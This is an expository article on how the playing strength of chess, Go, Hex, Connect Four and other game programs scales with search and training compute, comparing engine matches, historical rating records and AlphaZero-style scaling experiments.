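A player usually has to make a serious mistake to lose a game of chess. When both copies search more deeply, they make fewer of these mistakes and draw more games. Suppose the shallower copy makes a losing mistake in 40% of games and the deeper copy in 10%, and the game is a draw if both or neither do. If their mistakes are independent, the deeper copy wins 36% of the games and loses 6%, for a lead of about 108 Elo. If more compute then halves both copies' mistake rates, to 20% and 5%, the deeper copy wins 19%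 and loses 4%. Its lead falls to about 53 Elo, even though it still makes losing mistakes only a quarter as often as its opponent.

Leaving draws out of the calculation gives a rough idea of their effect. Around 2014 Adam Hair did this for the engine Gaviota in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. The table adds the same calculation for Houdini 3 and Fritz 6.

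| Program and range | Elo gain with draws | Elo gain without draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gaviota, doubling from 2,000 nodes and from 128,000 | 194, then 124 | 265, then 245 |
| Houdini 3, first doubling and last | 303, then 68 | 416, then 234 |
| Fritz 6, seventh ply and twelfth | 169, then 84 | 301, then 193 |

Draws explain most of the decline in Gaviota's gains, but less of the decline in the other two programs, whose wins per loss also fell. Houdini's ratio of wins to losses fell mostly during the first few doublings. Over the last six doublings, its ordinary Elo gain halved from 136 to 68, while its gain without draws fell only from 268 to 234. Laskos concluded that the ratio was nearly constant in longer searches and that any further decline was speculative. The last match had only 68 losses, so its true ratio could be anything from about 3 to 5.

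H. G. Muller, writing in the same thread as Hair, proposed avoiding the problem by starting the games from positions that are almost winning for one side. A small improvement in play should then change more results. The Stockfish project has since measured the effect of the openings in matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14. The newer version always had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the older one had up to eight times as long. Each match had more than 70,000 games.

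| Stockfish 14's time | Stockfish 17's lead, unbalanced openings | Stockfish 17's lead, balanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 164 Elo | 72 Elo |
| 4 times | 88 | 19 |
| 8 times | 46 | 7 |

With unbalanced openings, Stockfish 14 gained an average of 38 Elo from each of the first two doublings and 42 from the third. With balanced openings, it gained 26 from each of the first two and only 12 from the third. The programs and thinking times were the same in both cases, so the choice of openings determined whether the curve appeared to flatten.

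*Useful data* therefore recommends a measure that depends less on the openings. The engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, and each engine is scored on the pairs it wins, with a 2–0 result counting double and tied pairs ignored. The measure is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, so its points differ from ordinary Elo points. With balanced openings, each of the first two doublings was worth 52 points and the third was worth 53. With unbalanced openings, the corresponding gains were 61 and 48. The evidence for flattening over these three doublings is therefore weak, even though ordinary Elo gains drop sharply in the balanced matches.

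The gap can also be measured by how much extra time the older version needs to match the newer one. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17. In one-minute games, it needed 16 times as long, according to the project. Stockfish 17's lead was about 165 Elo at both speeds, with unbalanced openings, so similar Elo leads corresponded to very different amounts of compute.

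### Tree search with neural networks

Go is a useful comparison because draws are uncommon. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* measured KataGo, a leading Go program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its rating rose in a nearly straight line when the number of search visits was plotted on a logarithmic axis. The lines for stronger and weaker networks had similar shapes but different heights. Compared with no search, KataGo's latest network gained about 325 Elo with 8 playouts per move and about 1,762 with 512. The six doublings from 8 to 512 added about 240 Elo each on average. The paper estimates that 512 playouts took the network from the level of a weak professional to more than 600 Elo points above the best human.

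The chess results are much lower, partly because they cover longer searches. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, July 2026) reports tests of a small chess network with 3.45 million weights. Against a fixed set of Stockfish opponents, the network's rating was 2,448 without search and 2,734 with 800 simulations per move. Each further doubling, up to 12,800 simulations, added between 46 and 64 Elo. Alsakka described the rise as about 55 Elo per doubling, with no sign of saturation.

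However, the individual ratings had margins of error between 76 and 115 Elo. If these are independent 95% margins, the average gain could be between about 24 and 93 Elo per doubling, and the data are consistent with either a straight line or a gentle bend. An earlier series against a different set of opponents rose from 2,411 Elo at 100 simulations to 2,749 at 800, or about 113 per doubling. Together, the two series suggest that the gains shrank before 800 simulations.

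Alsakka's own work shows how misleading such margins can be. On a rating scale with an error of 89 Elo, a modified search seemed to match the ordinary one in a fraction of the time. In thousands of direct games, it was then about 200 Elo weaker with the same number of simulations. The measured gain from increasing simulations from 800 to 3,200 also depended on the opponent. It was 105 Elo against the Stockfish opponents but 260 when the two versions played each other.

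The search method can also affect where a curve flattens. With the same network, Alsakka's fixed-depth alpha-beta search reached 2,575 at 6 plies and 2,513 at 7, while Monte Carlo tree search kept improving. Alsakka attributes the difference to the averaging in Monte Carlo tree search, but argues that averaging can't remove a network's systematic blind spots. If so, a better network should be able to reach levels that a weaker one can't reach with any practical amount of search.

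A compressed version of Braun's chess network, 13 times smaller than the original, rose from 2,697 to 2,873 Elo when its search increased from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations. Even with 100,000 simulations, it was rated below the original network, which reached 2,925 with a hundredth as many. Between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations, the smaller network gained 176 Elo and the original gained 137, but each of the smaller network's ratings has a margin of error of about 60.

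The gains from extra search in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, may have almost disappeared in even longer searches. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported gains of only 1 to 7 Elo per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move. That threshold is about 30 times the longest search in Alsakka's test, so the two results do not conflict. Cscuile's result applied to one 2018 network, and draws could have hidden some of the improvement.

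## The historical record of chess and Go programs

Matches between copies of one program hold the software fixed, but over the decades programmers rewrote their software as computers became faster. The graph of rating against compute over that period looks much straighter than the curves for single programs. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) assembled such a record for chess and Go in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, which also covers weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

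Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program to Komodo 13.1, which played in the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. For the years up to 2006, they collected games between programs and humans from books, research papers and chess associations. By then programs had become too strong for human opponents, so the researchers used championship games between programs for later years. They measured compute as the number of positions a program examined per second.

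For Go, they inferred each program's level from the rank of its human opponent and the number of handicap stones, then converted ranks to Elo with the European Go Federation's scale. They measured compute in arithmetic operations per second, using data from 1990 onward because few earlier figures survive.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs compared | 31 | 104 |
| Elo per tenfold compute | 242 | 246 |
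| Variation in ratings that compute accounts for | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line | 180 Elo | 396 Elo |
| Growth in compute per year | 38% | 95% |
| Elo gained per year | 37.6 | 84 (since the 1970s) |

Both slopes correspond to a scaling exponent of about 0.6. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since compute is measured in different units for the two games and the ratings come from different pools. The Go programs also scatter widely. A typical Go program's rating differs from the trend line by as much as a 40-fold change in compute would shift it, compared with a change of about 5.5-fold for chess.

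When Deep Blue's engineers planned the hardware to beat Kasparov, they expected a similar gain, 200 Elo from each tenfold increase in speed, according to Thompson and colleagues. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, traces this emphasis on speed to the late-1970s program Chess 4.5. According to a timeline in Coding Horror's *Chess*, Deep Blue and its forerunners went from 50,000 positions per second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997. This 4,000-fold increase is about 3.6 tenfold steps, so the engineers' figure implies a gain of about 720 Elo from speed alone.

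### Time and compute rose together

Growth of 38% a year is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase, that gives about 34 Elo a year, close to the 37.6 that chess programs gained. At first sight, better software therefore explains almost none of the gain.

The calculation can't support that conclusion, because software also improved every year. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute was really worth *h* points, and better software added *s* points a year. Ratings would then rise by 0.14*h* + *s* points a year, and very different histories would produce the same total:

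| True gain per tenfold compute (*h*) | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from software (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 242 | 34 | 0 |
| 150 | 21 | 13 |
| 93 | 13 | 21 |

If compute and software both advanced steadily, a regression of rating on compute alone would give a slope of about 242 in all three cases. It could also account for 88% of the variation in all three, since that percentage measures how closely the ratings follow the line. Thompson and colleagues at one point attribute only the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms, but in their conclusion they credit computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it. Their conclusion is much easier to defend. Even the measure of compute includes some software progress, because more efficient code examines more positions per second on the same machine.

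As a check, they compared changes in rating with changes in compute, which removes any steady trend the two share. The slope in Go fell only to 209 Elo per tenfold increase. In chess it fell from 242 to 93, with a 95% range of roughly −15 to 201. The test is harsh because programmers may need years to take advantage of a faster machine, and the chess version is very noisy, with a typical error of 1,767 Elo, about ten times that of the main regression. The check therefore gives little reason to prefer 93 to 242, but it doesn't support 242 either.

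Thompson and colleagues argue that extra compute caused better results, citing mainly engineering experiments and the large sums people paid for faster machines. They concede that the experimental evidence may be weaker for chess after 1997, because cheaper computers may have given programmers less reason to prove that extra compute improved play. Matches between copies of one program with different amounts of compute clearly show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical slope comes from compute alone.

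### Swapping programs and hardware

A more direct approach is to run new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for such experiments. Christiano wanted to separate the progress due to bigger computers, better software, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

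The proposal has two matches. In the first, the old program plays on its original hardware, and the experimenter reduces the new program's compute until the two are even. This measures how much software has improved at the task the old program was built for. In the second, the new program plays on modern hardware, and the experimenter increases the old program's compute until it catches up. This result also includes the new program's adaptation to modern hardware. If the new program needed 1% of the old hardware's compute in the first match, and the old program needed 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute in the second, software progress would be a factor of 100 by the first measure and 10,000 by the second.

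The forum user hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, slowed down Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, until its rating fell to about 2,850, Kasparov's level. The slowed program ran at the speed of a 486 PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. hippke estimated that the advantage of modern software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used measured speeds of old processors to revise that approximate date to 1997. Ordinary PC programs of the period reached the same level only around 2006, so the software advance was still equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, was less suited to old machines and needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo.

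*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports the opposite test, using Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. Stockfish 14 won all of the first 1,000 games, which left the gap unmeasurable. Against Stockfish 13, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, for a gap of 941 ± 63 Elo. The table also covers the shorter time span between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13.

| | Stockfish 3, 2013 to 2021 | Rebel 6, 1994 to 2020 |
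|---|---|---|
| Increase in compute from newer hardware | 8 times | about 200 times |
| Old program's gain from it | 189 Elo | 274 Elo |
| Total gap between old and new | 379 Elo | 1,215 Elo |
| Share of the gap due to hardware | 50% | 23% |
| Old program's compute relative to Stockfish 13's in an even match | 32 times | about 800 times |

Hardware's share for Stockfish 3 would be 30% rather than 50% if the total gap were the 631 Elo measured in the Stockfish project's own tests. hippke concluded that no fixed percentage is right, because hardware's share shrinks as the time span grows.

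Rebel's result also gives a rough test of the historical slope. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase, a 200-fold increase (2.3 tenfold steps) should have added about 557 points. Rebel gained about half of that, or 119 per tenfold step, so much of the historical slope seems to reflect better software.

Two inputs make the estimate uncertain. hippke rated Stockfish 13 at 3,630 for this calculation but at 3,544 elsewhere in the same post, and the lower figure would cut Rebel's gain to 188 points. hippke also assumed that the old PC examined 90,000 positions per move, which would take it only about 12 seconds, judging by hippke's other benchmarks. If Rebel's old rating came from games with more time per move, the true increase in compute was less than 200-fold, and Rebel gained more from a given increase in compute.

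### Why the answer depends on the hardware

hippke's measurements also allow a rough comparison at two levels of hardware. On the old PC, Rebel rated 2,415 with 90,000 positions per move. Stockfish 8 reached 2,439 with about 17,000, so its software advantage was worth a factor of five. On the modern machine, Rebel rated 2,689 with 17.5 million positions per move. Stockfish 8 reached 2,716 with about 34,000, a factor of roughly 500.

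The software was the same in both comparisons. Rebel needed 200 times the compute to gain 274 points, while Stockfish 8 gained as much from one doubling because its searches were still very short. Both factors are approximate, since the figures combine different rating sources and assume that both programs use the same compute per position. The factor of five would also be larger if the old PC examined more than 90,000 positions. But an old program whose gains are shrinking will need ever larger multiples of compute to match a newer one, so software progress looks larger on faster hardware.

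The order of the changes matters too. The next table shows invented ratings for three programs, each written for a faster generation of computers. For every program, each tenfold increase in compute adds half as many rating points as the previous one.

| Compute | Program A | Program B | Program C | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,760 | 1,040 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 2,240 | 2,240 | 2,000 | 2,240 |
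| 100 | 2,360 | 2,480 | 2,480 | 2,480 |
| 1,000 | 2,420 | 2,600 | 2,720 | 2,720 |

Moving from program A on the slowest computer to program C on the fastest adds 720 rating points. If the hardware changes first, it adds 420 points and the software then adds 300. If the software changes first, the rating falls by 960 points and the hardware then adds 1,680. There is no reason to prefer either split. Program C is adapted entirely to fast hardware, so it is useless on the slowest computer and best on the fastest. Real programs have not been so specialized, since Stockfish 8 also beats 1990s software at 1990s speeds.

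### Why the historical line looks straight

The best ratings in the invented table rise by exactly 240 points per tenfold increase in compute, even though each program's gains shrink rapidly. The historical record probably looks straight for a similar reason. Programmers replaced each program before it reached the flattest part of its curve, and the new program could make better use of the next increase in compute. hippke likewise expects future engines' curves to flatten at higher levels of compute.

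In Go, for example, better software gave developers a reason to use more hardware. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, let programs turn large amounts of compute into better play, and in 2008 MoGo's developers moved the program to supercomputers. Yet in a graph of rating against compute, the whole improvement appears to come from compute. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that KataGo reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on a Go server with one processor core and a single playout per move. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large computing clusters. However, KataGo's network had already learned from a great deal of self-play, and a measure of speed during play leaves out the compute used for that training.

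The evidence from chess is less clear. Stockfish 8 gained 500 Elo when its search grew 256-fold to 17.5 million positions per move, while Rebel gained 274 from a roughly similar increase. But Stockfish 8 was playing copies of itself, which tends to exaggerate gains. In the time-odds matches between copies of 11 engines, the old program Fruit 2.1 gained more from each doubling than Stockfish 14 did, although frequent draws limited Stockfish 14's gains. So new software may have kept the line straight both by adding rating points at every level of compute and by making extra compute more useful.

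### The record up to 2026

The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list (SSDF) goes back to 1984, when the leading machine was rated 1,631. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady progress on the list up to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress. hippke considers the jump an artefact of that list. According to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Leela Chess Zero later became the first program rated above 3,600, with 3,610 after 297 games. The top rating has risen by an average of about 51 points a year since 1984, but the testers also moved to faster computers during that time.

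CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, adjusts thinking time to match one standard processor, an Intel chip sold in 2013, so progress on its lists comes mostly from software. On the blitz list that CCRL (2026) published in May, Stockfish 17.1 led with a rating of 3,792, and Chess Tiger 2007.1 had 2,704. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, closing this 1,088-point gap would take about 30,000 times as much compute. Stockfish ran on eight processor cores, so its hardware advantage was at most eightfold.

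Some of this software progress depended on computation done before play. Stockfish 12 added a neural network to its evaluation in 2020 and gained about 130 Elo over its predecessor, as Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. Ratings on fixed hardware hold search compute roughly constant, but not training compute.

The size of recent gains depends heavily on the test. In the Stockfish project's own matches, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over Stockfish 17, and Stockfish 19, released on 5 September 2026, gained up to 44 more. Ratings have risen much less on CCRL's list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)* gave a top rating of 4,090, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* gave 4,101 (Banks, 2026). The September update came too early to include Stockfish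 19. Each rating has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so the list can't show whether the best programs improved at all. Draws could explain part of the slowdown, since the six highest-rated programs on the main blitz list drew between 75% and 90% of their games.

The historical graph has also become harder to extend because leading programs now use different kinds of hardware. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela Chess Zero on graphics cards. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder (2026) agreed with another tester that no hardware configuration allows a fair comparison between them.

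## Training experiments in Hex, Connect Four and other small games

The historical record mixes changes in software, hardware and opponents. Researchers can separate their effects by training hundreds of programs with one learning method and varying only the size of the network and the amount of training. They usually use small games, which take little computing power to learn. For several of these games, a solver can work out who wins from any position, so researchers can check whether skill has stopped growing because the programs already play perfectly.

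Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, describe solvers that play Connect Four and 7×7 Hex perfectly. Connect Four has about 10^12 positions, and their solver evaluates most of them in under a tenth of a second. 7×7 Hex has about 10^22, too many for a general search, so their Hex solver relies on the geometry of connections. It determines only which side wins, and it plays arbitrary moves once every move loses, so it sets no traps for a weaker opponent. Perfect play therefore limits how much a program can score against a perfect opponent, but not how much it can score against a weak one.

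### Hex on seven board sizes

In 2021, Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. He set the ratings so that zero means perfect play on each board, using the leading Hex program, MoHex, as the reference.

The compute frontier has a similar shape on every board. With very little training compute, no program plays better than random. The frontier then rises by about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute, the same rate on all the boards, until it levels off at perfect play. The compute needed for perfect play grows about sevenfold with each step up in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9.

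These two figures can be used to predict results on other board sizes. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7, so two steps should multiply it by 49. Training to perfect play on the 9×9 board took about three hours on one graphics card (GPU), so 7×7 should take about four minutes and 11×11 about six days. The table also gives the predicted best rating after 18 minutes of training, a tenth of the time 9×9 requires. These predictions assume that GPU time is proportional to compute.

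| Board | GPU time for perfect play | Best rating after 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 4 minutes | 0 (perfect play) |
| 8×8 | 26 minutes | −77 |
| 9×9 | 3 hours | −500 |
| 10×10 | 21 hours | −923 |
| 11×11 | 147 hours | −1,345 |

The last two rows go beyond the boards that Jones tested. Each step up in board size lowers a program's rating by about 420 Elo for a fixed amount of compute, as long as the program is still on the straight part of the frontier. A researcher can therefore estimate the result of an experiment on a larger board from experiments on small boards, which take less compute.

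Jones also reports that with each step in board size, the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 Elo and the compute needed to improve on random play at all grows fourfold. These two figures are probably wrong. The six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 would add 3,000 Elo to the gap, but Jones's appendix gives the whole gap on the 9×9 board as only 2,000. The figures also conflict with the slope of the straight line. If the compute at the line's end grows sevenfold per step and the compute at its start grows fourfold, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 7/4, which adds only about 120 Elo to the line's height. The coefficients of Jones's fitted equation imply that the gap widens by about 270 Elo per step and the compute at the start roughly doubles. These figures are consistent with each other, because the ratio then grows by a factor of 7/2, which adds 272 Elo.

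The straight part of the 9×9 frontier rises 2,000 Elo at a slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, so it covers about four tenfold increases. It is much shorter on the smallest boards, so the larger boards provide most of the evidence that the line is straight.

### Replacing search with training

Jones also measured how much search additional training can replace. With ten times the training compute, a program needed only about one-fifteenth of the search compute to reach the same rating, until there was no search left to remove. For example, a program that needed to examine 1,500 positions per move would need only about 100 after ten times as much training.

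The extra training saves compute overall only if the program will play enough games. Suppose training uses *T* units of compute and all the program's future games use *P*. Ten times the training changes the total from *T* + *P* to 10*T* + *P*/15, which is smaller once *P* exceeds about 9.6*T*. The extra training is therefore wasteful for a program that plays a few test matches, but it saves compute for one that plays millions of games.

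A larger network needs more computation for each evaluation. When Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes the same amount of compute per move, the larger ones could therefore run fewer simulations. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend. When every program had more compute per move, the trend continued to larger networks. Under a tight time limit, a medium-sized network that searches more can therefore be a better choice than a larger one.

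### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros repeated the training experiment in 2022 with Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players place marbles on a 6×6 board, rotate one quarter of the board after each placement, and try to line up five. A position can have up to 288 possible moves, compared with at most seven in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros trained simple fully connected networks with layers 4 to 256 neurons wide, repeating each size six times from different random starting weights. The tournaments included 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, counting snapshots from different stages of training.

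When every network trained for 10,000 steps, long enough that more training would have added little, playing strength grew as a power of the number of parameters (adjustable weights). The best playing strength reached with a given amount of training compute also grew as a power of that compute.

| | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for network size | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Elo per tenfold network size | 352 | 348 |
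| Exponent for training compute | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Elo per tenfold training compute | 220 | 220 |

Averaging the six runs of each network size, instead of using the best ones, hardly changed the compute exponent, so the exponent does not depend on lucky runs.

Together, the two exponents predict how the best network size grows with compute. With ten times the compute, playing strength on the frontier grows by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. A fully trained network needs about 4.2 times as many parameters to become that much stronger, because 4.2^0.88 is also about 3.5. The best network size should therefore grow as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, and the sizes on the frontier matched this prediction. The remaining factor of 2.4 in compute is used for longer training.

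The frontier also shows that training a network until it stops improving wastes compute. Each network kept gaining rating points after it left the frontier, but by then a larger network would have gained more from the same compute. Neumann and Gros note that, if the same rule held in Go and chess, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to 100 times too small for their training budgets. They add that those games are much larger and that DeepMind used a different type of network.

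In both games, the straight lines bent only near the level of the reference player. In Connect Four this was the solver, and the largest networks were at most ten Elo below it, which means an expected score of at least 48.6%. The player who moves first can always win Connect Four, so a program can score against the solver only in games that it starts. If it starts half the games, it must take about 97% of the points in that half to score 48.6% overall, which leaves very little room for improvement.

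The Pentago check is weaker because the reference player could make mistakes after the seventeenth ply. Until then, it took optimal moves from a four-terabyte database of solved positions. After that, it relied on the best of the trained programs, run with ten times as much search.

Fogelson and colleagues cite the Hex, Connect Four and Pentago results as examples of performance that grows as a power of compute, and suggest that this growth may have no limit in games whose best strategy is unknown. These experiments can't test that suggestion, because the programs reached or approached perfect play in all three games.

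### Why Hex has a steeper line

Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data, more than twice their own. The toy model with random numbers falls between the two, with an exponent of 1, or 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses that slope as a baseline for judging AI agents built on language models. Measured against this baseline, extra compute improved play more than extra independent attempts would in Hex, and less in Connect Four.

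Neumann and Gros say the reason for the difference is unclear. They suggest it could be the games or the networks, because Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also avoided tuning their training settings, apart from one that controls how randomly the programs play. They expect better settings could change the exponents, much as later work on language models corrected early estimates of how those models scale.

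Connect Four and Pentago allow draws, unlike Hex, but a rough calculation suggests that draws are not the main reason for the gap with Hex. A program with ten times its opponent's compute scores about 95% on the Hex line, compared with 78% on the Connect Four line. For draws alone to explain this gap, the two Connect Four programs would have to draw about 37% of their games. That seems high for such unequal players, especially in a game that the first player can always win.

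The method of computing ratings also affects the slope, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. When Jones rated the Hex programs only by their results against one top program, the slope rose to 600. Nobody has yet trained the same networks with the same settings on both Hex and Connect Four and compared the slopes, so it is hard to say whether an exponent depends on the game or the training method.

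### Checking individual moves

A program can have a rating close to the solver's and still misjudge many positions. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four networks, without search, on positions from random games. As the networks grew, the policy output improved but stayed far from the solver's choices even at the largest size, while the value output improved and then became slightly worse. Search corrects many of these errors during play, and strong players rarely reach the strange positions found in random games.

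For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four, had them play 60 games against themselves, and compared every move with a solver's. The programs chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but every game contained at least one mistake, usually within the first two moves. In a small sample of 56 positions reached by random play, the programs agreed with the solver only 59% of the time.

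These programs were probably much weaker than Neumann and Gros's best networks. Those networks stayed within ten Elo of the solver, which they could hardly have done if they often lost a winning position on the first or second move. The solver's scores also favour the fastest win, so a slower winning move may count as a mistake even if the result is the same. But the comparison shows that training AlphaZero on a solved game does not guarantee perfect play.

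Kong and colleagues suggest that early mistakes spoil the training data, because AlphaZero uses the final results of games as labels. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the solver scored as lost for the player to move, that player still won because the opponent also made a mistake. The network would learn from such a game that the position was good.

Boige and colleagues tried a training method that avoids these labels and uses no tree search. For each position, the network estimates the value of every position one move ahead, and the best estimate becomes the training target. The targets become accurate first near the end of the game, where the result is certain, and then for earlier positions. Researchers had long avoided this kind of direct value learning because it can become unstable, but all 20 runs in Connect Four and all 20 in 7×7 Hex trained smoothly.

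The resulting networks estimated positions more accurately than networks trained by AlphaZero with as many as 512 simulations per move. They also played well when looking only one move ahead, which takes at most 7 network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in 7×7 Hex. Against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, the one-move program was about 30 Elo weaker in Connect Four and about 140 Elo stronger in Hex. In Othello and 9×9 Go, it lost to an AlphaZero program with 200 simulations, but that AlphaZero program became stronger when it used the new network's position estimates in its own search.

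Boige and colleagues did not measure how ratings grow with training compute, so ratings under their method could rise faster or slower with compute than AlphaZero's. Their results do show that AlphaZero uses more compute than the game requires to reach a certain level, so the frontiers in Hex and Connect Four apply only to one family of methods.

### Why a power law might arise

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) propose that a curve can follow a power law in several games because of how often different positions occur. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

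Zipf's law describes collections in which a few items are very common and most are rare. In its simplest form, the *n*th most common item occurs 1/*n* times as often as the most common one. The words in a long text roughly follow this pattern, and so do openings in human chess and Go.

The pattern comes from the way game trees branch. Imagine a game in which every position offers seven moves, players choose at random, and different sequences never lead to the same position. Each of the 7 positions after the first move occurs in one game out of 7, each of the 49 after the second in one out of 49, and each of the 343 after the third in one out of 343. The 300th most common position is in this last group, so its frequency is close to 1/300. Frequency therefore falls in steps that follow the line 1/*n*, where *n* is the position's rank. In real games, the rules and the players' preferences smooth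 out the steps. Neumann and Gros found exponents of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 in AlphaZero's training games; an exponent of 1 would give 1/*n*.

They connect this to a theory of language models by Michaud and colleagues (2023). The theory assumes that a network learns separate small tasks, starting with the most common, and that each task takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. A network twice as large then learns twice as many tasks. If the frequency of the *n*th task is proportional to 1/*n*^α, the error from unlearned tasks falls as a power of the network's size, with exponent α − 1.

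Neumann and Gros found a similar order of learning in Connect Four. The networks evaluated common positions more accurately than rare ones, and larger networks were more accurate overall. This was surprising because the common positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve. A conventional solver takes much longer on the most common positions than on the rarest. The networks' accuracy on a position therefore seems to depend mainly on how often it appeared in training.

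The results only partly match the theory. Accuracy declined gradually as positions became rarer, whereas the theory predicts a sharp drop between tasks a network has learned and those it hasn't. What a network learns from one position also helps with similar ones, so positions aren't separate tasks. The formula can't apply directly to positions either, because it requires α to be greater than 1, and the exponents in the training games were mostly at or below 1.

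Neumann and Gros tested whether the frequency of positions affects how ratings scale by changing how randomly their trained Connect Four programs chose moves. With less randomness, the programs repeated the same games more often, which changed how often each position appeared. The exponent for network size also changed, even though the programs were no more or less likely to choose an optimal move. Neumann and Gros conclude that the distribution of positions causes the change in the exponent.

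This is good evidence that the slope depends on which positions come up in the test matches. It is weaker evidence about the origin of the power law, because the programs had already finished training. At the lowest levels of randomness, between 75% and 90% of the positions came from a few repeated games. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that no complete theory yet connects the frequency of positions to Elo. A more direct test would be to train programs on data with a different frequency distribution and see whether the exponent changes as predicted.

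### Larger networks that play worse

Neumann and Gros found an exception in their 2022 experiments with Oware, a game in which two players move seeds around a board of twelve pits and capture them. Ratings rose with network size at first, as in the other games, but the largest networks were clearly weaker than medium-sized ones, a decline called inverse scaling. The second paper reports the same pattern in Checkers.

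Playing strength declined as networks grew, but the compute frontier didn't, and it can't fall because it records the best program at each compute budget. In Oware, smaller networks set the frontier, and it still rose in a straight line over several tenfold increases in compute. Its exponent was only 0.37, or about 150 Elo per tenfold increase. Neumann and Gros doubt this figure because the larger networks never reached the strength they should have had.

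A limit on how well Oware can be played would flatten the curve but would not explain its decline, because a larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros also trained a second group of Oware programs with different settings, and these reached higher ratings than the first group ever did. Without this second group or a solver, someone might have concluded from the first curve that the programs were close to the best possible play.

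The researchers first suspected the format of the network's input. Their Oware networks received the number of seeds in each pit, while the Connect Four and Pentago networks received only zeros and ones. In a toy problem with a similar failure, large networks trained well once each new network had to beat the old one before replacing it.

Their later explanation is based on the shape of the game tree. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up, so games end in a huge number of different positions. In Oware and Checkers, captures empty the board, and many games reach the same few endings. Two Checkers kings, for example, can stand on the board in only 992 ways. Late positions are therefore among the most common in the training data. In Oware, the 100 most common positions all come from the opening, but late positions make up more than 80% of the data beyond about the 160th most common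 position.

Larger Oware networks were more accurate than smaller ones on late positions but less accurate on early ones. Accuracy matters more in the opening, which requires good judgement, than near the end, where even a weak program can find the best move by searching. The largest network's early-game accuracy improved during training and then declined, while its late-game accuracy kept improving.

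Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the training targets for early positions keep changing as the programs improve, since the result of an opening depends on how well both sides play afterwards. A nearly finished game has the same result whoever plays it, so its target stays the same. A large network can fit many of these late positions, and it may settle on weights that suit them and then fail to relearn the openings.

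This mechanism is still a hypothesis, and some of the evidence doesn't fully fit it. Removing all late positions from the training data does not fully fix the problem in Oware. In Checkers, the shift from early to late positions is more gradual, so its effect is harder to see. Retuned Oware programs also did better, which shows that training settings matter and that the shape of the game tree can't be the whole explanation. If that shape is an important cause, Go and chess should be less affected, because their games usually end with many pieces still on the board.

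### Games that self-play fails to master

AlphaZero can also have more trouble learning a game as the game gets larger. In Nim, players take turns removing tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. Perfect play follows a simple rule, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that AlphaZero-style programs struggled more to learn Nim as the number of heaps and tokens grew.

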